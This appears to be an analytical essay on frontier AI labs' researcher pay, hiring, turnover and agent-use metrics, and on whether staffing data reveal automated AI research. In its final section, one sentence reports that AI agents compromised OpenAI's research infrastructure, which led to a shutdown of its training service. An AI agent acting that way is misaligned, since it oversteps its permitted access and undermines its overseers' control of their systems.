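In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from its rivals for its new superintelligence lab. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, written during the campaign, reported at least 16 recruits, ten of them from OpenAI. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, visited candidates at home and sometimes brought homemade soup.

Press reports put the largest signing bonuses at $100 million, but the companies disagreed about that number. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts the dispute. Altman and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, both said Meta's offers were real, and Mann thought them cheap compared with the value the companies create. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of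 pay.

Both accounts could be roughly right, because Meta paid its recruits in shares as well as a salary and a signing bonus. The shares usually depended on performance and could take longer than the standard four years to vest (become the employee's property). A package worth $100 million on paper might therefore include much less cash, and someone who left early could lose most of the rest.

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had spent 11 years at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founding Thinking Machines Lab. According to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the package could have reached $1.5 billion if he had earned the highest bonuses and Meta's shares had done extremely well. He refused it, then returned to Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

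Tulloch stayed for about a year at most. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models on 8 September. His reasons were unclear. He was famous as one of the industry's best-paid employees, but the $1.5 billion figure is for an offer he turned down, and nobody outside Meta knows what he earned.

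Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI models at Apple, reportedly received a pay package worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and Apple declined to make a counter-offer.

Companies sometimes pay for researchers through licensing deals, which don't show up in pay figures. Google paid $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal that also brought the company's two founders back to Google. One of them, Noam Shazeer, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026. Huxiu counts at least six deals of this kind, worth more than $40 billion in total. Much of that money goes to investors, so it is hard to tell how much the buyers paid for the researchers.

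### Cash, share awards and gains at Anthropic

Anthropic's filings are a more reliable source, though they cover every kind of job. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the cost at $107,000 per worker each month. DoNews' *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (2026) reports that $1.1 billion of the third-quarter total was for share awards. The rest covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. At that rate, the average employee costs about $1.3 million a year, roughly $830,000 in shares and $460,000 in everything else.

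Anthropic's cost per employee has risen steeply. Its total staff costs in the first half of 2026 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier. Headcount growth can't fully explain this, although Anthropic attributed the increases in stock and cash pay to it, according to EconoTimes. Headcount grew 5.6-fold over the 21 months to September 2026, so it must have grown by less than that between the two half-years. If it grew at a constant rate, average staff increased about 2.7-fold and cost per employee more than doubled.

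Anthropic's rising share price may explain much of this. Companies generally record a share award at its value on the day they grant it, so giving each recruit the same number of shares costs more as the price rises. Anthropic may also have hired more senior people or had to match rivals' offers. The filing figures don't distinguish these causes from an increase in what researchers produce.

These costs exclude later gains in the share price. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values employees' options and restricted stock at an average of $43.9 million per worker at that price, before subtracting what employees must pay to exercise their options. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 '대박'⋯직원 평균 주식 보상 580억원*, reports an exercise price of only $2.91 a share, so more than 96% of the listing price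 was gain for employees holding options.

These gains depend heavily on when people joined. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. A junior employee who joined early may do better than a senior executive who joined just before the listing. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of Amodei's $18 million pay in 2025 was in stock. His founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the listing price.

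### Pay in China

Top pay in China is lower but has also risen quickly. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), citing the outlet Tech Planet, reports that core specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance's Seed team, DeepSeek and Kimi routinely receive 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) or more a year in cash and shares. Recruiters say that senior DeepSeek researchers no longer find offers below 20 million yuan competitive.

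华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that a few people on each model team earn more than 100 million yuan a year, and that each large company has perhaps 10 to 20 people earning above 10 million. Ordinary front-line researchers earn 2 million to 3 million, and the minimum they will accept has risen from about 1 million to 2 million in a year. Doctoral interns working on core problems at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Two years earlier, the average doctoral intern earned about 10,000 yuan a month.

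Interns' pay has therefore risen roughly tenfold, while the minimum for front-line researchers has doubled. The comparison overstates the rise in interns' pay, because it compares a select group with an earlier average. Even so, such a rise would be surprising if AI had already made beginners unnecessary. These figures come mostly from recruiters and unnamed employees, and recruiters benefit when candidates expect high pay. The figures also mix cash with shares. One candidate's 6 million yuan offer from ByteDance included options, a bonus and "Doubao shares", which ByteDance gives only to staff in its AI businesses and offers to buy back.

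| Pay | Date | Amount | What it includes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's highest offers | summer 2025 | up to $100 million | cash bonus or whole package | disputed |
| Meta's offer to Tulloch | 2025 | up to $1.5 billion | top bonuses and large share gains | reported; refused |
| Pang at Meta | 2025 | hundreds of millions of dollars over several years | whole package | reported |
| Average Anthropic employee | third quarter of 2026 | about $1.3 million a year | cash, benefits and share awards | calculated from filing |
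| Average Anthropic employee | November 2026 | $43.9 million in total | value of options and stock at listing | calculated from filing |
| Senior DeepSeek researchers | late 2026 | at least $2.78 million a year | cash and shares | recruiters' estimate |

### Why employers might pay so much

The demand view is that pay is high because too few people can do the bottleneck tasks. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) observes that companies are racing to automate research while placing extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct it. One recruiter thinks only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training.

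If this explanation is right, pay for choosing and interpreting experiments should rise as automation advances, then fall sharply once AI can do those tasks too. Pay for implementing experiments should weaken much earlier. The best evidence would come from comparing pay within one company. If research engineers' pay stagnated while pay kept rising for the people who set the research direction, an abundance of money would be a poor explanation for the rise.

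High pay could also reflect how much compute a good researcher controls. A researcher who found a way to cut Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs by 1% in the first half of 2026 would have saved the company $89 million, even if AI had done none of the research. AI agents would make good decisions even more valuable, so pay for the best researchers should keep rising faster than pay for the rest until AI can make those decisions as well as they can.

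The multiplying effect of chips is hard to tell apart from the bottleneck explanation, because both predict high pay for good judgment. But a company could double its compute without automating anything. If pay followed compute budgets among companies with equally good AI tools, the multiplying effect would be the better explanation.

Employers may instead be paying for what a researcher knows about a rival's methods. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe", and it covers model size, the mix of training data and the tricks that make training work. A single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a recruit who knows what failed elsewhere can save a company a lot of money. Zhou Chang, who had worked on multimodal pre-training at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year, and his work there laid the foundation for its successful Seedance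 model.

As automation advanced, recipes would lose value if agents could easily rediscover them, but they might gain value if companies published less. Under this explanation, a recruit from a rival should earn more than an equally able academic, and that premium should shrink as the recruit's knowledge goes out of date. Pang's package fits this explanation poorly, because Apple was not among the leading developers of AI models and its methods were unlikely to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Meta.

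Some employers pay to keep people away from rivals. Huxiu argues that buyers base their offers on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. An employee of a large Chinese technology company described a more aggressive tactic to 华尔街见闻. His company had identified the ten most important people at a competitor and planned to approach them all. If they wouldn't join, it would encourage them to found start-ups and help them find investors. That would weaken the competitor even though the company gained no researchers and perhaps no recipes.

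The premium for keeping staff from rivals would disappear if AI let companies replace anyone quickly, but grow if automation left a company dependent on a handful of people. Large payments to researchers who take on no new work would be evidence of this premium, since the employer would gain little except keeping them from a rival. Fear of poaching can also inflate headcount. A ByteDance employee said that Seed keeps two teams with similar skills in some core areas so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other.

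Finally, the companies hiring researchers have a lot of money. Huxiu puts the four largest cloud companies' planned 2026 capital spending at more than $700 billion, about 7,000 times a $100 million offer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover its staff costs for about 19 years at the third-quarter rate. If money is the main cause of high researcher pay, pay should follow funding whether or not automation advances, and a financial squeeze should reduce pay for salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Huxiu warns that a squeeze may come because technology companies are borrowing more to pay for data centres.

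Plentiful funding explains how a company can afford to spend so much on researchers, while the other explanations address why it would choose to. Several are probably true at once. If funding fell but pay for a few researchers held up, that would show that something besides plentiful money was supporting it.

### Counting who joins and who leaves

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the best public counts of moves, which come from the British firm Zeki Data. In August 2026, Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki included research scientists, research engineers and members of technical staff, but excluded managers, interns and customer-facing staff. It may undercount because some people have no public profile.

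| Company | People joining for each one who left | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

The growth rates are the most direct evidence so far that research and engineering teams have expanded along with the rest of these companies. But they appear to be averages since 2022, so a recent slowdown might not show up in them.

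The ratios are less informative about loyalty than they look, because they also depend on how fast a company grows. If two companies each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten, their researchers are equally likely to leave. But if one company grows by 150% that year, it must recruit 160 people, or 16 for each one who left, while a company that grows by 10% recruits 20, or two for each one who left.

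DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2. Automation seems an unlikely cause, although the displacement view would predict such a fall if AI were reducing the need for researchers. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These companies have similar tools, so they would have had little reason to hire people whom automation had made unnecessary. Current and former staff gave Nolan more ordinary reasons for the departures, including low morale, cash offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research and moved closer to product work.

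Zeki also reports a "net loss" of expertise in language and multimodal models at DeepMind, because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind may still have gained such specialists overall, since with two joiners for each leaver, about 31 of them would arrive for every 19 who left.

In the SignalFire analysis that Fortune reported in 2025, eight people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

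Counts based on news reports are much less stable. Keenable found 38 moves by named researchers between January 2025 and 20 August 2026. A week later, Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) found 51. Probably few if any of the extra 13 moves happened in that week, so most of the difference probably came from changes in the search. Journalists also write more about famous recruits, which may be why Meta dominates these lists.

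### Where Meta's 785 departures come from

The Huxiu essay gives a very different picture of Meta, reporting that it hired 778 research scientists in twelve months and lost 785. That would be a net loss of seven despite the industry's most expensive recruitment campaign. Huxiu republished the essay on 7 November 2026 from a WeChat account called 宁明亮Seerning. The essay attributes the figures to an August 2026 count by People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn data. It notes that the data rely on what users write about themselves and on keyword searches, so they allow only rough comparisons between companies.

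People in AI estimated that 19% of Meta's research scientists, or 785 people, left in the year, which implies a total of about 4,100. Meta Superintelligence Labs had just under 3,000 people in all roles after the cuts of October 2025, so the total must include researchers elsewhere in the company. Those cuts fell within the same twelve months, so some of the 785 had probably lost their jobs rather than chosen to leave.

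The timing may also explain why Zeki found that three people joined Meta for each one who left. Zeki's ratio covers 2025, including the summer recruitment campaign, while most of the year that People in AI studied came after Meta had frozen hiring in its AI division. Zeki also counted engineers. Neither figure is good evidence that AI replaced Meta's researchers.

The same count gives a median tenure of 0.8 years for researchers at Anthropic. Growth alone could explain such a short tenure, even without high turnover. People in AI found that Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150% in a year. At a steady rate, that means doubling roughly every nine months. If nobody left, half of the researchers would have joined since the last doubling, and the median tenure would be about 0.76 years.

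Nearly three quarters of Anthropic's researchers had reportedly joined within twelve months. With 150% growth and no departures, the share would be 60%. The gap could mean a fair number of people left, or the keyword search picked up existing employees who had changed job titles.

### Compute, new companies and automated research

Moves between companies could reveal more about automation if researchers chose employers for reasons connected with it. For example, if agents can carry out experiments, a researcher with more chips can get more done, so researchers should move to companies with plentiful compute. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that leading researchers say access to compute matters to them. But researchers needed chips for experiments long before agents could help. Compute also can't be the only attraction, because DeepMind has Google's compute and is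 still losing people to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Leading researchers have also founded many companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. If agents can do work that once needed a large staff, small teams like these could compete with frontier companies. Some Chinese start-ups with about a dozen core engineers already pay at least as much cash as large technology companies.

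Investors' enthusiasm and researchers' frustration at being asked to work on products are a simpler explanation. Two of Silver's former colleagues founded Reflection AI in 2024, when agents could do little research. A better test is whether the new companies produce frontier results while staying small. Their funding alone can't settle this, because a company could spend a billion dollars on chips for agents, on ordinary training runs, or on hundreds of employees.

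Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025 (Fortune, 2026), but four of its co-founders left within about a year, several of them for OpenAI or Meta. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that good tools have made small, well-funded teams as productive as large companies. If they had, the founders would have had less reason to join a large company.

One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. A cluster of senior researchers moving into such teams would show what companies are trying to do, as the teams' job adverts do, but not how much research they have automated. Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job.

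Expectations of automation may affect researchers' moves before automation itself does. Axios reports that some researchers expect their expertise to command a premium only briefly, because AI may later do more of the work. Someone who believed this would want to earn money quickly, or own shares in a company that might benefit from automation. An approaching stock market listing creates the same incentive. When OpenAI let employees sell shares in October 2025, more than 600 of them sold about $6.6 billion worth, an average of roughly $11 million each. Anthropic's employees were more reluctant to sell in April 2026, which could reflect confidence in automation or just hope for a higher price at the listing.

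### Whether pay favours one view

Pay for leading researchers has risen, but not in a way that only one of the three views predicts. Stagnant pay would have counted against the demand view, but larger compute budgets, the search for recipes, defensive hiring or plentiful money could have raised pay just as much.

Automation is also unlikely to have caused the original surge, because Meta made its offers in the summer of 2025, when participants in CSET's workshop still thought AI was most useful for engineering tasks. Expectations of automation may have contributed, since a company that believed the race would soon be decided would pay more to have the right people in time.

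The Chinese figures are harder to reconcile with the displacement view, because pay has risen for interns and front-line researchers as well as for stars. This is evidence that companies have not widely replaced these people so far. However, ChinaTechNews reports that companies that once made offers to middling candidates now concentrate on those with the strongest records. Pay could therefore keep rising for everyone they hire, even if they hire fewer people.

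The composition view depends on the ratio of high to low pay, which neither Anthropic's filing nor the reports of Meta's offers include. In China, the pay gap between interns and front-line researchers seems to have narrowed, but there are no comparable earlier figures for the people at the top.

Suppose, as a rough judgment, that pay for leading researchers had a 0.9 probability of rising if AI was doing half of the research and 0.8 if it wasn't. Seeing pay rise would then move an observer from 30% to about 33% confidence that AI was doing half of the research. As with research hiring, a fall in pay at a company with plenty of cash and compute would be much harder to explain without automation.

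## How late staffing signals arrive

A researcher who starts work at a frontier company today accepted the job weeks or months ago, and a manager requested the position before that. Staffing data therefore reflect decisions that companies made when they had weaker models. Economists call such a measure a lagging indicator because it changes after the thing it tracks. Even a lag of a few months matters here, because a company's use of AI can now change greatly in that time.

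### From a better model to a smaller team

Suppose a frontier company trains a model that can do much of a research engineer's work. Its teams first have to adopt the model and learn what it does well. Managers then revise their budgets, open fewer jobs and perhaps withdraw some adverts. Candidates already interviewing may still get offers, and people who have accepted offers will still join. Outsiders notice only when adverts disappear, employees update their profiles or the company files a new headcount.

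The best evidence on this whole chain comes from ordinary employers. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from January 2023. Large companies put new software through legal, security and purchasing checks, which are easiest to arrange during a scheduled contract review with the supplier. These companies already used other GitHub software, and their review dates were set before Copilot came out, so Raymond and Dillon could compare companies that had reached a review with those still waiting for one.

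Reaching a review made a company only 8.6 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot after six months, and 19.3 points more likely after twelve. Technical hiring began to fall about five months after the review. After a year, it was 7.6% lower and there were 14% fewer open technical jobs. For companies that bought Copilot because of the review, Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring fell by 29%, but the margin of error includes no effect.

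Headcount barely changed. The average company had 823 technical employees and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring meant about 16 fewer hires over the year, or 2% of its technical staff. Raymond and Dillon could not distinguish this change from chance. They calculate that detecting the gap would take about two years, even with data on thousands of companies.

Frontier companies can move faster through the early steps because they own the models and their staff use them before customers do. They can also change their budgets quickly. In eight weeks, OpenAI went from promising slower growth to planning 3,500 extra staff, as Fortune reported. The later steps are harder to shorten because they depend on candidates and their previous employers.

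Westmark's (2026) analysis for the recruiting software company Ashby, *Recruiting Operations Benchmarks*, covered 93,000 jobs. The median technical job took 75 days from opening to first hire, compared with 60 for a business job, and interviews took only about 18 of those days. SHRM (2026), an association of human resources professionals, puts the median time to fill a non-executive job across all kinds of work at 39 days.

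Westmark also found that junior jobs took 52 days to fill and senior ones 71. This difference could mislead anyone who tracks the mix of junior and senior staff. If a company froze new openings at both levels at once, junior hires would stop nearly three weeks before senior hires, and during those weeks AI would seem to be replacing junior staff.

A recruit then has to leave the old job. Employees in the United States customarily give two weeks' notice, while British contracts often require one to three months. Non-compete clauses can add much more time. California bans them, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, where courts enforce clauses they consider reasonable. According to TechSpot, people working on DeepMind's Gemini models often face six-month restrictions, and senior researchers may face a year. A former employee quoted by Business Today (2025) called a year "forever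 in AI" and asked who would want to sign someone who couldn't start until then.

An engineer moving between two Californian companies might therefore start about three months after the advert appears (75 days plus two weeks). A senior DeepMind researcher with a one-year restriction might take more than 14 months. Some spend the restriction on garden leave, when DeepMind pays them in full but bars them from working. They could still appear in DeepMind's headcount long after they stopped doing research there.

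Share awards affect when people leave. Technology start-ups have traditionally made new employees wait a year for the first 25% of their shares, according to Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Anyone who leaves before then gets none, so a wave of hiring can produce a wave of departures just over a year later. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reports that OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. xAI reportedly made a similar change. If more of OpenAI's recent recruits left in 2026 than in 2025, the new rule would be a simpler explanation than automation.

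### Why companies close the gap slowly

Even a company that knows it needs fewer people rarely gets there at once. Labour economists often describe this with the partial-adjustment model, which King and Thomas (2003), in *Partial Adjustment without Apology*, write as

*N*ₜ − *N*ₜ₋₁ = *κ*(*N*\* − *N*ₜ₋₁).

Here *N*ₜ is the number of staff in the current period, *N*ₜ₋₁ the number in the previous period, and *N*\* the number the company wants. The company closes a fraction *κ* of the gap in each period, where *κ* is between 0 and 1.

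Suppose a company has 100 researchers, automation reduces its desired number to 60, and it closes a quarter of the remaining gap each quarter. After one quarter it has 90 researchers. After two it has 82.5, a drop of only 17.5% when its desired number has fallen by 40%. It still has about 73 researchers after one year and 64 after two years.

The usual justification is that fast changes cost disproportionately more than slow ones. In a version that King and Thomas credit to the economist Thomas Sargent, the cost of hiring rises with the square of the number of people hired in a period. Hiring 40 people in one quarter then costs four times as much as hiring ten in each of four quarters, because 40² is 1,600 and 4 × 10² is 400. This is plausible for research teams, where the people who interview and train newcomers would otherwise be running experiments.

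In a growing company, the same model can produce a large drop in hiring with no fall in headcount. If the company with 100 researchers had wanted 200, it would have hired 25 in the next quarter. If automation cuts the number it wants by 40%, to 120, it hires only five. Hiring has dropped by 80%, but the research team is still growing, so headcount data would show only a slowdown, which could have many causes.

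A company that wants to avoid layoffs can also stop hiring and wait for people to leave. If 10% of the remaining staff leave each year, reducing headcount by 40% takes almost five years. It takes nearly two and a half years at 19%, the rate that People in AI estimated for Meta's research scientists, and about 17 months at 30%. People may leave less often when rivals have stopped hiring too. If automation reached every frontier company at about the same time, headcount could therefore fall more slowly than past turnover suggests.

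The smooth curve in the partial-adjustment model describes many employers together better than any one of them. King and Thomas cite a study of seven manufacturing plants by the economist Daniel Hamermesh, who found that a plant's employment stayed constant for long periods, with occasional large jumps. The plants' combined employment seemed to adjust smoothly. There are only a few frontier companies, so their staffing may well move in jumps, as Meta's did when it cut about 600 AI jobs in one month. A year with little change in staffing at one company is therefore weak evidence that it has the number of researchers it wants.

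### Old adverts, late profiles and annual filings

Faults in the data add further delay. On 21 August 2026, the longest-running advert that FirstIn found at OpenAI, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. Seven others had been open for two years or more, including one for an alignment researcher. FirstIn suggests that such jobs have very high standards or unattractive pay, or that nobody accepts them. Alternatively, OpenAI may keep some of the adverts open so that it can hire through them repeatedly.

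Standing adverts keep the number of open roles up after recruitment has stopped. If a company has 50 research adverts and 20 of those are standing adverts, it could stop opening research jobs and still have 20 adverts on its careers page a year later. The number of new adverts each month is a better measure, provided the analyst recognises old jobs reposted with a new date.

Hiring can also change while the adverts stay the same, because a company could go from hiring ten people through an advert to hiring one. Outsiders would not notice if a company stopped approaching senior researchers privately, since it never advertised those jobs.

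Professional profiles show a company's size more reliably than changes in its size. Raymond and Dillon took their employment data from Revelio Labs, which relies mainly on LinkedIn profiles. They compared its headcounts with those in companies' annual reports and found a correlation of 0.76 for size but only 0.58 for yearly changes. People may wait months to add a new job, and a title such as "member of technical staff" does not show whether someone does research. People can also rewrite descriptions of old jobs, so an analyst looking for changes in researchers' duties might be reading a description of a 2022 job that was written in 2026.

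Filings are accurate but infrequent. Anthropic's registration document of 26 October 2026 gave a headcount less than four weeks old, which is unusually recent. Listed American companies normally publish their headcount once a year, in the annual report. If Anthropic's workforce began to shrink in January 2027, the first annual headcount to reflect this would probably be the figure for the end of 2027, published in early 2028. Quarterly accounts give staff costs sooner, but share awards can raise those costs while the number of employees falls.

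Random variation also delays the signal, because a single company hires few researchers. Anthropic hires roughly 25 a month, according to an estimate based on its filed headcount and its adverts. If hires are independent, a company hiring at that rate will typically see the monthly number vary by about five in either direction by chance. A 7.6% fall, like the one after Copilot reviews, would mean two fewer hires a month, and even a full year of data would barely distinguish it from chance. A 40% fall would mean ten fewer hires a month and would be noticeable within a month or two.

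### When staffing changes before the work does

Some companies adjust their staff before AI can do the work, according to the *Harvard Business Review* survey in Davenport and Srinivasan's *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential* (2026). In those cases, staffing is a leading indicator of automation that may never happen. Angelo (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of those companies, 80% had reduced their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. If cuts usually followed successful automation, one would expect at least some correlation.

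A company can have good reason to cut hiring before AI can do the work, because a new employee is a kind of investment. Suppose that recruiting and training a research engineer costs half a year's pay, and that the engineer's work is then worth 25% more than the pay. The company needs two years to recover that cost. If it expects AI to take over the job in 18 months, it should not hire, even if AI can do none of the work today. Research hiring would then fall 18 months before automation arrived.

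Altman described a milder policy at his January 2026 town hall, where Futurism quotes him as saying that the right approach for OpenAI was to "hire more slowly but keep hiring". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which allows a rough test of how far it acts on its own forecasts. If it needed two years to recover the cost of a recruit, it would have had little reason after March 2026 to hire researchers whom that system could replace, and it was openly recruiting researchers that month.

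A good researcher probably repays the cost of hiring in much less than two years, so this does not show that OpenAI doubts its forecast. But hiring becomes more informative as the forecast date approaches. If the cost takes six months to recover, adverts for research jobs that the automated researcher could do should become rare from about September 2027. If OpenAI is still opening many such jobs in early 2028, either the automated researcher is late or the company expects to need people alongside it.

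Expectations can raise hiring too. In the model that King and Thomas describe, the number of staff a company wants today depends partly on how productive it expects workers to be later, because it can't hire them all at the last moment. A company that believed agents would soon make each researcher twice as valuable would start recruiting now. An outsider might take that recruiting as evidence for the demand view and conclude that agents were already doing the routine work, when the company only expected them to do it later.

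Outsiders can rarely tell whether a change in hiring reflects automation that has already happened or automation that managers expect. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that their estimates may include the effect of managers' beliefs about what AI will do. Hiring at their companies fell gradually as Copilot spread, which fits a response to actual use better than a sudden change of plan at the contract review. But managers could also have become more optimistic about AI as they saw Copilot being used.

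The clearest sign that AI had taken over a company's research work would come some time after the company stopped hiring, if it kept up its pace with the smaller team. A company that had stopped hiring too early would have to resume recruitment or accept slower research.

### Which signal is likely to move first

At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $150 in early July 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart described by Willison (2026). The rise took about eight weeks, which is less time than the median technical job takes to fill. Someone who applied in June and started in September might have found the job organised quite differently. Even if such a jump had immediately cut the number of researchers a company wanted by 40%, the partial-adjustment example implies that headcount would have fallen by only 6% or 7% in those eight weeks.

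The table gives rough estimates of how soon each signal could change after a company decides to hire fewer researchers.

| Signal | Soonest likely change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New research adverts | days or weeks | plans can reverse, and some hiring is private |
| All open research roles | one to three months | standing adverts remain |
| People starting work | about three months | earlier offers and non-competes |
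| Headcount from profiles | six months or more | late updates and vague titles |
| Filed headcount | up to 14 months | covers every kind of job |

Among staffing signals, new job adverts are likely to change first, because a company can stop posting them the day it changes its hiring plans. The pay in new offers could change just as fast, but outsiders see few offers. Chan and colleagues class tests of AI on research tasks as leading indicators of automation. Those test results should change before any staffing figure, unless a company adjusts its hiring based on what it expects future models to do.

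Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The share of junior technical recruits who went into coding-heavy jobs fell from 72% to 52%. Recruits are a small part of an established workforce, so the mix of new hires can change this much while the mix of all staff looks almost the same. At a frontier company, the equivalent early sign would be fewer new adverts for junior research engineers who mainly implement other people's experiments.

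Raymond and Dillon also checked the companies' hiring of accountants, whose work Copilot does not do, and found no decline. Outsiders could make a similar comparison at Anthropic or OpenAI by checking whether new adverts for research engineers stop while those for accountants and lawyers continue. The same change might take another year to appear in headcount.

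## How staffing figures compare with companies' own measures of automation

Until June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. Most companies take about that long to hire an engineer, so headcount could hardly have reflected the change. Outsiders learned of it when OpenAI published the figure on 6 September, along with other measurements of how its researchers use agents. Anthropic published its own measurements eleven days later.

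### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI adds up its agents' running time and converts it into eight-hour workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates this as 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday. A researcher who left four agents running for a little over six hours would reach that figure. Running time doesn't measure output, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. An agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds a full workday to the total, and a faster model that finishes a job in half the time adds half as much.

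In mid-August, the median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of model usage a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. The average Anthropic employee costs about $1.3 million a year, so at list prices the heaviest users' agents may cost more than the users do, though running them presumably costs OpenAI less.

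OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The volume of output is a poor measure of planning, though, because a decision to scale up a recipe takes a few sentences and the code to do it may take thousands of lines. Agents could therefore have a large influence on decisions even if planning remained a tiny part of what they wrote.

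A task can pass to AI without anyone leaving or headcount changing, and technical help is one example. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, and success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those may well be the most open-ended ones, since it is easier to check that a bug is fixed than that an idea was good, so the published rates could overstate how often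 agents succeed.

In August, OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. More agents could explain the increase, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

The summer was an unusual time to measure automation, because OpenAI's research was disrupted in ways that staffing data would not have shown. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Some of the agents' extra hours may have gone into rebuilding that infrastructure. In August, OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra models, and the chips allocated to them fell by another 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved about 85% of that computing to other models.

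### Code and leadership at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known measure of automation is the share of its code that Claude writes. It was above 80% in May 2026, and Anthropic's October securities filing put it above 90% for September. This is easy to mistake for a staffing figure. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a viral post that misreported the May figure as the share of the company's engineers who had "moved to agents". Claude could write 80% of the code if every engineer used it for most tasks, or if a minority used it to produce enormous amounts.

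Code per engineer has grown even faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that it was eight times the earlier level, but cautioned that this overstates the productivity gain. The filing's figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate how the eightfold increase in code affected research. Kwa (2026) concludes that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about code. As a simplified example, suppose research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, because code is only one of its ingredients. Eight times as much code then doubles research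 output. But if agents need twice as many lines as a person for the same task, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and research output grows by a factor of about 1.6.

At the same rate, 45 times as much code would give 3.6 times as much research. The extra code would also need far more checking, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

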